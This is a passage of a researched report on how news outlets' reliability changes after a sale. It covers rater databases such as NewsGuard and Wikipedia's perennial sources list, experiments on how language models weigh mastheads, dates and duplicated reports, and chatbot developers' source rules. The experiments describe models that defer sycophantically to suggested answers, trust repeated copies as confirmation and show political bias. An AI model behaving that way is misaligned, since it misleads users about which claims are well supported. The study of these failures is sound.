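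Suppose 500 publications change hands in a year and reporters expose ten of them as ruined. If reporters find nine in ten of the ruined ones, there were about 11, and the rate is roughly 2%. If they find only one in ten, there were about 100, and the rate is 20%. Readers can't tell from the ten published stories which rate is right. Knibbs's work suggests that the number of undiscovered cases could be large. *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, an awards entry for her Wired series, describes a second network of revived newspaper sites that she found after the first. This network was probably based in Poland and included the nearly century-old Clayton Register. To estimate the rate properly, someone would have to draw a random sample from a list like Detailed's and examine each publication before and after its sale, including those where nothing newsworthy happened.

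## How human raters keep judgments of outlets current

Reporters write about ruined publications only when they notice them. Raters try to be more systematic, and keep lists of hundreds or thousands of outlets with a judgment on each, which an assistant could consult instead of relying on its memory. Three of the best-known raters are NewsGuard, an American company; Media Bias/Fact Check, a small site that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015; and Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who keep a list for their own use. Such a list helps with an outdated reputation only if someone revises the entry after the outlet changes.

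### How the raters reach a judgment

NewsGuard's journalists score sites from 0 to 100. The table shows the points for each criterion in NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish much false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
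| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives details about them | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none, and calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. If an analyst thinks a site will fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment before it publishes the rating. A senior editor and both chief executives review every rating. Publishers can also complain afterwards, sometimes successfully. In 2019, after the Daily Mail objected to its site's poor rating, NewsGuard reviewed the site again and, according to Nieman Lab, admitted a mistake and changed the rating.

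These criteria catch some kinds of decline better than others. The revived Ashland Daily Tidings, for example, reworked a competitor's stories, hid its owner and used other people's names. A site like that could fail the criteria on responsible reporting, ownership, leadership and authorship and still score 64.5 if its stories were otherwise accurate. NewsGuard doesn't usually expect corrections from a site in its first year, but if the site still hadn't published any after that, its score would fall to 52.

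A newspaper that lays off reporters and stops covering the local council might lose no points from NewsGuard, because none of its criteria measures how much an outlet covers. The hedge fund Alden Global Capital bought the Chicago Tribune in May 2021 and soon offered its journalists money to leave. In September 2022, NewsGuard's score for the paper was still about 92. That score may well have been up to date, since a smaller newsroom can keep correcting errors and labelling advertisements.

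Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets on political leaning and factual reporting. Higher numbers are worse on its ten-point scale for factual reporting, and a site with 7 or more gets a "low" or "very low" rating, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Publishers can write in to contest an entry, but Van Zandt's team decides whether to change it. Each entry shows when the team last updated it and generally counts failed fact checks from the past five years. The entry for a newspaper sold a year ago would therefore still count four years of the old staff's work.

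Wikipedia's editors judge a source by debating it on a public noticeboard, not by calculating a score. Their list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, summarises the result with a label such as "generally reliable", "no consensus" or "generally unreliable". The strictest label short of a ban on links is "deprecated", which means that editors should hardly ever cite the source. Editors don't ask the publisher for comment before labelling a source, though anyone can start a new discussion. The list includes only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so a small-town newspaper is unlikely to appear on it.

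The labels can differ by subject. Wikipedia's editors consider Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science, but that judgment doesn't extend to its other coverage or to local Fox stations. Separate labels work much better than a single score for a captured broadcaster whose football reports are still reliable.

### How often raters look again

In 2019, News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* said that NewsGuard updated its ratings at least every three months. NewsGuard now says only that it updates them "periodically". But its *Updates to Ratings* lists events, good and bad, that prompt an immediate review, including a change of owner or leadership, a high-profile error and a major journalism award. Reviewing an outlet after a sale is close to raising the hazard, or the assumed probability of a change, in a change-point model.

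*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examined how NewsGuard's ratings changed over time. According to a summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website, NewsGuard reviewed each source every 249 days on average between 2019 and 2024, and scores changed about every 570 days. Over the same period, the database grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288. Reviewing that many sources every 249 days takes about 49 reviews a day, and doing so every three months would take about 135.

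If NewsGuard missed a sale and its reviews were evenly spaced, someone would look at the outlet again after about four months on average. That is sooner than the press reported the changes at Silicon Canals and the Tidings, which took ten months to two years. But the first review after a sale might come too early to find anything. At the television stations Sinclair bought, the loss of local coverage was still growing in the third year.

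The 570-day figure doesn't measure how quickly NewsGuard notices a decline. A score can rise because a site has added its owner's name to a page, and NewsGuard says nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated changed something to get a better score. Lühring and colleagues found that ratings had been fairly stable since 2022, which could mean either that outlets rarely change or that raters rarely notice when they do.

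No study seems to have measured how long raters take to change an outlet's score after a sale. Researchers should be able to do this by matching the monthly copies of the database that Lühring and colleagues used with the ownership records that Ewens and colleagues collected. They would also need to check the outlet's articles, since an unchanged score is correct if the new owner changed nothing.

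There is some indirect evidence that Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings reflect recent work. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) had a language model judge articles from 300 sites and used the results to predict the sites' factuality ratings. Predictions were right 90% of the time when all articles counted equally and 95% when recent ones counted more. But only about five sites account for the improvement, and the researchers also switched from raw counts of articles to proportions, which could explain some of the improvement.

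Wikipedia's perennial sources list gives the year of the latest discussion of each source and marks some discussions as "stale". In June 2025, the entries from Baidu Baike to The Cradle in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2* had 13 such marks, all on sources rated reliable or without a consensus. Cracked.com, which editors had rated unreliable and last discussed in 2015, had no mark. This is only part of the list, but it suggests that editors are more willing to re-examine a good reputation than a bad one, so a source that has improved may wait longer for a new rating.

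### Ratings with dates

Wikipedia's editors sometimes split a source's rating by date. They rate the technology site CNET generally reliable up to October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it. They have no consensus on the next two years, when executives pressed writers to be kinder to advertisers. They rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, when CNET, still under Red Ventures, began publishing error-filled articles written by an AI tool.

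Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of CNET's claims were right before the sale and 65% were right after November 2022. An assistant that applied today's rating to every article would trust a 2018 article about phone batteries far too little. If it relied on CNET's old reputation instead, it would trust a 2023 article about savings accounts far too much. It could avoid both errors by using the rating from when each article was published. NewsGuard's written profiles record a site's earlier ratings, but its browser extension shows one score beside a link, however old the article is.

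Raters who attach dates to their ratings can also revise them retroactively. Wikipedia's editors downgraded CNET in February 2023 but applied the lower ratings from October 2020, when it was sold, so articles published between those dates lost their old rating too. An assistant that keeps notes on sources should record both when each change took effect and when it learned of the change.

Ratings are hardest to keep current for the most recent period. The publisher Ziff Davis bought CNET in August 2024, and according to the June 2025 entry, the reasons for the poor rating might no longer apply. The rating hadn't changed, though editors had discussed CNET again that year and said their concerns about advertisers' influence were unresolved. Readers of the entry can see that the rating may be out of date, which they couldn't learn from a score alone.

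For Newsweek, editors chose 2013 as the dividing line and judge later articles case by case. They blame IBT Media, which bought the magazine that year, for putting clickbait ahead of good journalism. Before that, according to Nieman Lab, The Washington Post Company had sold Newsweek in 2010, the new owner had soon merged it with The Daily Beast, and the print edition had closed in December 2012. A single date is a simplification when an outlet changes this often, so an assistant should probably be less sure of articles published close to that date.

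BuzzFeed News has no formal split by date, but according to its entry, some editors advise more caution with articles published after the layoffs of January 2019. It closed in 2023, and its archive is still online. A closed publication has no current standards to rate, so the only useful judgment is about the period when each article appeared.

### Whether to rate the owner

After several disputes over sites owned by Red Ventures, an editor proposed rating all the company's sites together for the period in which it owned them (Wikipedia, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 430*, 2024). Supporters argued that Red Ventures bought sites that ranked well in search results and then filled them with cheap AI-written articles, and that volunteers would always be too late if they had to prove this again for each site. Most participants wanted to rate the company's sites as generally unreliable.

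Opponents thought it unfair to condemn one publication for what happened at another. Their best example was Lonely Planet, whose printed guidebooks The New York Times had run through a detector during an investigation, finding almost no sign of AI writing. Several supporters accepted this and limited their proposal to websites. One opponent suggested that editors bring up Red Ventures' record whenever they discussed a site it had bought. This is much the same as using a buyer's record to set a starting probability, and it allows that a site may still prove reliable.

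Editors have also kept an outlet's rating after a sale. In Wikipedia's *Archive 472* (2025), one editor recalled that Hardcore Gamer stayed rated as reliable after a company known for weaker sites bought it, because nobody had evidence that those sites' practices had spread to it. This is fair to the publication, but any decline will go unrecorded until someone gathers the evidence.

The Red Ventures debate also exposed a limitation of Wikipedia's software, which warns editors about deprecated sources by checking web addresses. It can't distinguish articles published before a sale from later ones unless the address includes a date. An AI search system that blocks whole sites has the same limitation, and would have to check each article's date to apply a rating that covers only a certain period.

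### Why agreement doesn't show that ratings are current

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Other researchers have reported a correlation of 0.81 between Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. Raters with quite different methods therefore rank outlets similarly, so the ratings are unlikely to be mostly one organisation's whims.

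Raters can agree because they are all out of date. Suppose two raters each call the same 50 outlets good and another 50 bad, and then five of the good ones become unreliable. If neither rater notices, the correlation between their ratings is still 1. If one corrects all five ratings and the other corrects none, the correlation falls only to 0.90, which is still higher than the 0.81 reported for Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. The correlation can therefore be strong even when a rater has missed every change, because it mostly reflects the many outlets that haven't changed.

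Lin and colleagues suggest regularly recalculating their combined ratings to find sites whose scores are falling. Disagreement between raters could also help. If one rater has recently marked an outlet down and the others haven't, the others' reviews may be older, so an assistant shouldn't simply side with the majority.

### NewsGuard's scores beside chatbot answers

On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension now shows its ratings in ChatGPT and Gemini responses, next to each rated source that the chatbot cites. Only people who install the extension and subscribe can see the scores, and a subscription is $4.95 a month after a free trial. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cited the Russian state agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100.

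The extension labels sources after the chatbot has chosen them. It can warn a reader about TASS, but nothing in the announcement indicates that the scores affect which pages either chatbot opens or what it writes. The reader also has to decide what to do with an answer that draws on one source scored 95 and another scored 15.

NewsGuard sells its ratings to companies and individuals, and has a chatbot that uses only sources NewsGuard rates as reliable. The announcement cites NewsGuard's audits of chatbots as evidence that people need the ratings, so the company is selling a remedy for the problem it describes. The ratings may still be good, but outsiders should test whether they improve answers.

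Coverage is also limited. The extension has scores for more than 13,000 sites, but about three-quarters of the sources in the database that Lühring and colleagues studied were American. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) found genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India among the most-shared unrated sites. An assistant that treated a missing score as a bad sign would penalise these outlets for being outside NewsGuard's main markets.

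### The dispute over political bias

American conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of favouring the left. Right-leaning sources in its database average 26 points and left-leaning ones 61, according to the summary on Giglietto's website, although only a third of sources have a political label. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that many conservative outlets score higher than similar liberal ones. In 2024 its co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz pointed out that Fox News outscored MSNBC.

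A fair rater would also produce a gap in the averages if the two groups behaved differently, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the ratings are biased. Lühring and her co-authors think different behaviour is the likely explanation. In Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), she says that the American market contains many right-wing sites that don't follow professional editorial practices. The researchers also checked sites by hand in three countries and found that NewsGuard missed almost none with substantial traffic, and that the omissions didn't favour either side.

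Critics can object that this takes NewsGuard's standards for granted. Its agreement with other raters only partly answers them, since Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in the combined score. A stronger test would have reviewers judge articles from both sides without seeing the publishers' names, then compare their judgments with NewsGuard's.

The dispute has also reached government. Brendan Carr, whom President Trump chose to lead the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to technology companies to discourage them from working with NewsGuard. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard. The FTC also approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that they did not steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics or a third party's view of their journalistic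 standards. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing protected speech. Complaints have come from the left too. The owner of Consortium News sued NewsGuard for defamation, and a federal court dismissed the case in March 2025 because the owner hadn't shown that NewsGuard acted with actual malice.

Fear of being accused of partisanship could make ratings less current. A rater that downgrades a broadcaster after a political takeover can expect that accusation, so it has a reason to wait for overwhelming evidence. AI developers have a similar reason to avoid using the ratings at all.

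An assistant can reduce its exposure to the dispute by looking at the separate criteria instead of the total score. Anyone can check whether a site names its owner or published a correction in the past year, while the two criteria worth the most points depend much more on judgment. Applying a cutoff to the total is even riskier. When the German tabloid Bild fell below NewsGuard's cutoff of 60, the measured share of untrustworthy links among those posted by politicians of the far-right AfD party roughly doubled, almost entirely because of that one change. An assistant using the same cutoff would have abruptly switched from trusting Bild to rejecting it.

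## Controlled experiments on how models treat named sources

An assistant that doesn't consult a rater's list has to rely on its own assessment of an outlet. Researchers can ask a model for that assessment directly, or they can change only the publisher's name on a text and see whether the model treats the text differently. The second method is closer to what happens when an assistant answers a question.

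### Asking models to rate outlets

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked models to rate the credibility of news sites from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 for a site they didn't know. The latest version, from 2025, covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models saw only each site's web address, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Yang and Menczer compared the answers with expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had combined.

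The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with the experts'. The models differed from the experts in similar ways, which is another reason not to rely on a second assistant's opinion.

Larger models declined to rate more sites than smaller models from the same company did, mostly sites with few visitors, while the smaller models made more mistakes. Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand and found that models had rated some sites they had failed to identify or had confused with others. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org. A model that confuses two organisations with similar addresses may well struggle with two that have held the same address in different years. For a small local paper, a refusal is more useful than a guess because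 it gives the system a reason to look the paper up.

The researchers also examined 2,683 sites with a known political leaning in the United States. Compared with the experts, seven of the nine models were significantly more generous to left-leaning sites than to right-leaning ones, with GPT-4 and o1-mini the exceptions. If the experts themselves lean left, the models' bias is larger than this comparison suggests. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when the prompt told them to identify as a Republican, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when told to identify as a Democrat. Ratings from models told to identify as an Independent were the closest to the experts'.

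GPT-4o gave Reuters the top score and mentioned its "long history of providing reliable news". That is a good reason to trust Reuters, but a model could give the same reason for any old newspaper that had just been sold. Yang and Menczer's study can't show how much of the disagreement with experts comes from outdated opinions, because political leaning and gaps in the models' knowledge would also lower the correlation. They also removed inactive sites, using a list of popular sites from September 2022. This was sensible for their purpose, but it probably excluded many of the abandoned web addresses that new owners buy. A better test for outdated opinions would compare the models' accuracy on outlets whose expert rating had recently changed with their accuracy on the rest.

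### What models say and what they choose

Khan and colleagues tested whether a model's stated opinion of an outlet predicts how it judges that outlet's stories. They had ChatGPT write 25 pairs of short news stories, each pair on one topic but in different words, and attached the names of real outlets. Each of twelve models then played a news editor and picked the story with the higher journalistic standards. An outlet's score was the share of its comparisons it won. If names made no difference, every outlet would win about half. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two outlets had higher standards.

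The table shows the standard deviation of the outlets' scores, in percentage points, for five of the models. It would be 0 if a model ignored names, and about 29 if the model ranked the outlets strictly and always chose the higher one.

| Model | Asked outright | Choosing between stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 21 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 29 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21 | 4 |
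| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 11 |

When asked directly, three of these models answered as if they had a nearly complete ranking of outlets. They followed it less strictly when they had stories to read, and DeepSeek-Llama hardly followed it at all. The order of the outlets could also differ between the two conditions, by an amount that varied widely between models.

An assistant's answers about a newspaper therefore don't reliably show how it will use that newspaper as a source. An assistant might correctly tell a user that the Ashland Daily Tidings has closed, but still choose an article from the paper's revived site the next time someone asks about the school levy.

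A model's preference for a source can depend on the subject. When comparing identical papers labeled with different journals' names, models chose The New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of comparisons on health but only 19% on computer vision. An assistant needs to make similar distinctions to keep trusting a captured broadcaster's football reports while doubting its political ones. But Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences among news outlets depended less on the subject, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

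It isn't clear where these preferences come from. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The content of what people write about an outlet presumably matters more than how often they mention it, so a few damning reports about an outlet's sale could have a disproportionate effect.

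### When the name and the text disagree

Khan and colleagues also used real news from AllSides, a site that puts left, centre and right-leaning articles about the same event side by side. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. In some runs the researchers swapped the outlets' names, so a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning newspaper's name. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they largely chose articles under those names even when the articles themselves were right-leaning.

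The swap resembles a political takeover in which a newspaper keeps its name but people with different views write its articles. If a new owner had moved a centrist newspaper to the right, these models would probably have kept choosing its articles. The test doesn't show that they would have accepted false articles, since the three articles differed mainly in slant. Several of the smallest models chose among the articles fairly evenly, whichever source names were attached.

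Liao and Cao also varied the quality of the evidence. They wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One attributed the facts to named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The table converts one model's average scores into the probability that it would call the page a credible news source.

| Name on the page | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
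|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet, such as Reuters | 99% | 83% |
| Distrusted outlet, such as the National Enquirer | 27% | 1% |

Better sourcing helped under either kind of name but didn't reverse the verdict. Yet when Liao and Cao asked the model whether the article cited specific named sources or records, its answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the name. If a newspaper has lost its reporters, its articles may show the loss, for instance through vaguer sourcing, and a model could detect this but still rate the page by the newspaper's name.

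Studies conflict on whether telling a model to ignore a source's name works. In Liao and Cao's test, a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the name by 89%. Khan and colleagues told their models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources, which made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Liao and Cao's articles were clearly well or badly sourced, so a model could judge them by their sourcing instead of the name. Khan and colleagues' AllSides articles were professional work on the same events, and the names may have been the easiest way to tell them apart.

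Models seem to respond better when the prompt tells them what to look for. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48% of the time, and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. Telling a model to check who runs a site and since when might therefore work better than telling it not to be biased, though none of these studies tested this.

Hiding a source's name is more dependable than asking a model to disregard it. When Eldifrawi and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 only the text of articles it was unlikely to have seen in training, the model couldn't identify the 60 sites they came from. But an assistant that never saw names couldn't use what it correctly knows about outlets that haven't changed.

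### Addresses, bylines and dates

Someone who buys an abandoned site often gets only its web address, as the buyers of TUAW did, but the address alone may be enough to influence a model. Liao and Cao found that a bare address, with no masthead or logo, affected one model's judgment about one and a half times as much as the evidence in the article did. In another family of models, the address's effect grew with model size, from a quarter of the evidence's effect in the smallest model to three times the evidence's effect in the largest.

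Khan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested ranked outlets similarly whether they were identified by name or by web address, as long as the name and address looked alike. This lets a model recognise nytimes.com as The New York Times, but it may also help an impostor whose address resembles a newspaper's name.

An author's name had much less effect. It mattered less than the evidence in all seven models Liao and Cao tested, and barely mattered in most. Models like these would have been hard to fool with Space Daily's invented NASA engineer, but they would also have missed it when a newspaper's best reporters left.

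Khan and colleagues also replaced outlets' names with facts about them, including their age. Models often treated "established in" a certain year differently from the equivalent age in years, though both give the same information. An outlet's founding date is weak evidence, as the fake Tundra Drums site showed. The date the present management took over is more useful, but a model that handles founding dates inconsistently might mishandle that one too.

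Models also tend to rank a passage higher when it has a newer date. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took 100 search results for each question and added invented publication dates. The lowest result was dated 2025, and each one above it was a year older, back to 1926. Seven models then reranked the results by relevance. All of them moved newer-looking passages up, which made the top ten between 0.8 and 4.8 years newer on average. Fang and colleagues also had models choose between equally relevant passages. When they put an old date on the preferred passage and a new date on the other, up to a quarter of the choices reversed.

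A revived site that posts every day could therefore benefit from both its old name and its new dates, because an assistant that prefers the newest articles will tend to choose the ones that the site's old reputation doesn't cover.

### Names with no reputation behind them

All the outlets so far were real, so a model's response to one could reflect both what it learned about that outlet and how it treats newspapers in general. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the two by inventing both the sources and the facts. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, such as two tables that gave different nationalities for the same person. They attributed the facts to made-up government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals, then had thirteen open-weight models choose between the two answers.

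Their measure of source preference is

preference for X over Y = P(answer A, when X supports A and Y supports B) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% chance when it sees the two tables without sources. If that rises to 62% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the model's preference for the agency on that question is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference the model already had for A. Schuster and colleagues averaged the result over all the pairs, and showed each pair in both orders because many models favour a table based on its position.

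Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the thirteen models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All thirteen tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations, and most slightly favoured a newspaper named after the place in question.

These results strengthen the concern about lookalike sites. Models trust an invented newspaper about as much as newspapers in general because its name sounds like a newspaper's, and they trust it slightly more if it is named after the right town. The results also suggest that correcting a model's memory has limited effect. An assistant that forgot everything it had learned about a ruined local paper might still trust the paper's site more than it trusts a resident who had attended the council meeting.

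The preference for government sources is reasonable in most cases, but Schuster and colleagues note that institutions can be captured. A model with this preference would have favoured the new wording on the CDC's autism page over an individual scientist who pointed to the studies.

Labels can also lower trust for reasons unrelated to a source's record. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to a person from China.

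Schuster and colleagues also found that models' stated preferences often differed from their choices. They made 195 comparisons between a model's stated preference for one of two source types and the preference shown in its choices. In 139 of them, both favoured the same type but the stated preference was stronger. In 38, the stated preference favoured the other type.

The researchers then let the models answer that the question couldn't be settled, which was the correct answer every time. Most models rarely chose this answer, and some gave it a probability below 1%. When two unfamiliar newspapers disagree about a levy, an assistant should often tell the user that it can't decide between them, but these models would usually have picked one.

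### Repeated claims

Repeating a claim could reverse the models' preference for institutions. Schuster and colleagues attributed one answer to a government agency and the other to two social media users, each with a copy of the same table. All thirteen models preferred the social media users' answer, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. The shift was only 6 points when a single table carried both users' names, but 30 when the same user appeared twice with the same table. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text, not to the number of people behind it. Telling them to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining a model produced a larger improvement.

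An assistant will often find repeated text in real searches. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 19% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 were agency stories and 40 came from newspapers with the same owner. A company that buys twenty newspapers can run one article in all of them, and an assistant may mistake the copies for wide agreement.

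Metales and colleagues then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, reported by invented outlets. The table gives the share that each model accepted as true. The note told the model that all the reports were reprints of one agency story.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with the note | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
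| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 treated copies of a report as confirmation, even when a note explained where the copies came from. Extra copies had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be chance. With the note, it accepted none of the claims. But when three reports made the same claim in different words, it accepted every claim, and it still accepted 36% when a note said the reports were rewrites of one story. The operators of the revived Tidings and TUAW sites reworked other publications' articles in this way, and they are unlikely to label them as rewrites.

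When the researchers credited the three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News instead of invented outlets, no model accepted more of the claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to 50%. The models may have treated identical text from three organisations with their own reporters as odd, though the experiment can't confirm this.

### Telling a model about a source's record

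Most of these experiments measure opinions that a model already has. To correct an outdated opinion, an assistant must also respond to new information about a source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) come closest to testing this. They used four much newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, then told the model that a source supported a particular wrong answer and had been right on a certain percentage of earlier questions. The higher the percentage, the more often the models switched to the source's answer.

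This is more encouraging than *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, in which two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when its stated accuracy was zero. But a model can follow better sources more often and still give each the wrong weight. The source also had no name, so the models had learned nothing about it in training. If a prompt reported that a famous newspaper had been right in only 60% of recent checks, the model would have to weigh that figure against everything it had learned about the newspaper.

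Models also differ greatly in how readily they adopt a suggested answer. On questions where the suggestion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was misled much less often, but it also missed more valid corrections.

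Shapira and colleagues found that instructing models not to defer to users also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The same trade-off could affect how assistants judge news outlets. An assistant like Opus 5 might keep trusting a newspaper despite a sound report that its newsroom had closed, while one like Sonnet 5 might stop trusting a good newspaper because of a rival's accusation. Developers who make an assistant less gullible may therefore make it slower to update its opinions of newspapers, unless they test for both problems.

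Models were especially likely to accept an answer that came from a lookup tool, so an ownership record from such a tool would probably persuade them. Most were nearly as likely to accept an answer when a user merely reported that the tool had returned it, so a false report of a sale would be almost as persuasive as a real record.

### Old models and a missing experiment

Many of the tested models are small or old as of December 2026. Yang and Menczer's nine date from 2024, and most of Khan and colleagues' twelve have fewer than 15 billion parameters, with knowledge cutoffs between December 2023 and January 2025. Schuster and colleagues used models of up to 72 billion parameters but made them answer without reasoning first. Today's assistants can reason at length and look up a publisher, so they may do better.

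Using a larger model may not help by itself. Source preferences were generally stronger in the larger models that Khan and colleagues tested, and Liao and Cao found the same with mastheads. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note about copying when smaller models did not. A more capable model may have stronger preferences among outlets and also be better at revising them when given the facts. These studies don't show which effect would be larger for a newspaper that has just been sold.

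Neither Khan and colleagues nor Schuster and colleagues changed an outlet's owner or told a model when the outlet's management had changed. Other studies vary an article's date or a source's stated accuracy, but none gives a model articles from before and after the sale of a newspaper that appears in its training data, along with a dated notice of the sale.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run with Khan and colleagues' method. If a model picks a well-known newspaper's story over an equally good one from an unknown outlet 80% of the time, the researchers could add a notice that a new owner had dismissed the whole newsroom in March 2025. The model should still pick the newspaper's stories from 2024 about 80% of the time, but its stories from 2026 only about 50% of the time. If both figures fell, the model would be trusting the newspaper less regardless of the date, and if neither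 did, it would be ignoring the notice. The researchers could use a second notice, saying that the new owner had kept all the staff, to test whether the model was responding to the dismissals or only to the change of owner.

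## What public chatbots are told to do about sources, and what audits find

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each combine a model with a search tool and rules from its developer, so they may handle sources better or worse than the same models do in experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their general rules, and several organisations have tested which sites the chatbots cite.

### The published rules

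*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training but acknowledges that Claude won't always live up to it. It classes search results, other tool outputs and shared documents as "conversational inputs", and Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment about all of them. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. Claude should treat any instructions on a page as information, not as orders.

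This passage leaves Claude to decide which websites are unreliable and doesn't mention that a website's reliability can change. An assistant could follow it and still repeat stories from the revived Ashland Daily Tidings because of the newspaper's earlier good reputation.

The programming tool's approach would also be risky for newspapers. A programmer often notices quickly when a tool goes wrong, but a false report about a school levy looks just like a true one. An assistant that trusted every established newspaper until it had clear evidence of a fault would ignore news that a paper had been sold, even though a sale is a reason for some caution before anyone finds an error.

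The constitution is stricter about messages supposedly from Anthropic. Claude should be suspicious of them unless it can verify them, because people may imitate the company to manipulate Claude. The same reasoning applies to a web page supposedly from a newspaper, since buyers of old web addresses also profit from imitation.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, which can't anticipate every situation. They think rules make the most sense when errors are very costly, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last two conditions seem to hold here, since Liao and Cao found that a masthead often outweighs the evidence in an article, and some site owners already exploit trusted names. A narrow rule would therefore fit the constitution's reasoning fairly well. For example, an assistant could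 be required to check who runs an unfamiliar local news site before relying on it in an answer about an election. The check would add some time to every such answer, and it shouldn't become an excuse to ignore small outlets, because the constitution warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar role for the models behind ChatGPT, and its goals include preventing serious harm to users and others. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. None of the five values is specifically about sources. Honesty and transparency could reasonably require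 ChatGPT to disclose that a "newspaper" it cites belongs to a political group, but ChatGPT would first have to find that out.

### NewsGuard's election audit

Two audits from autumn 2026 concern partisan sites that imitate local newspapers, which researchers call "pink slime." Tow Center's *Pink Slime* found that both progressives and conservatives funded such sites, but the vast majority belonged to Metric Media, a network of more than 1,100 sites with ties to conservative and pro-business groups. Most pink slime sites had no locally reported content.

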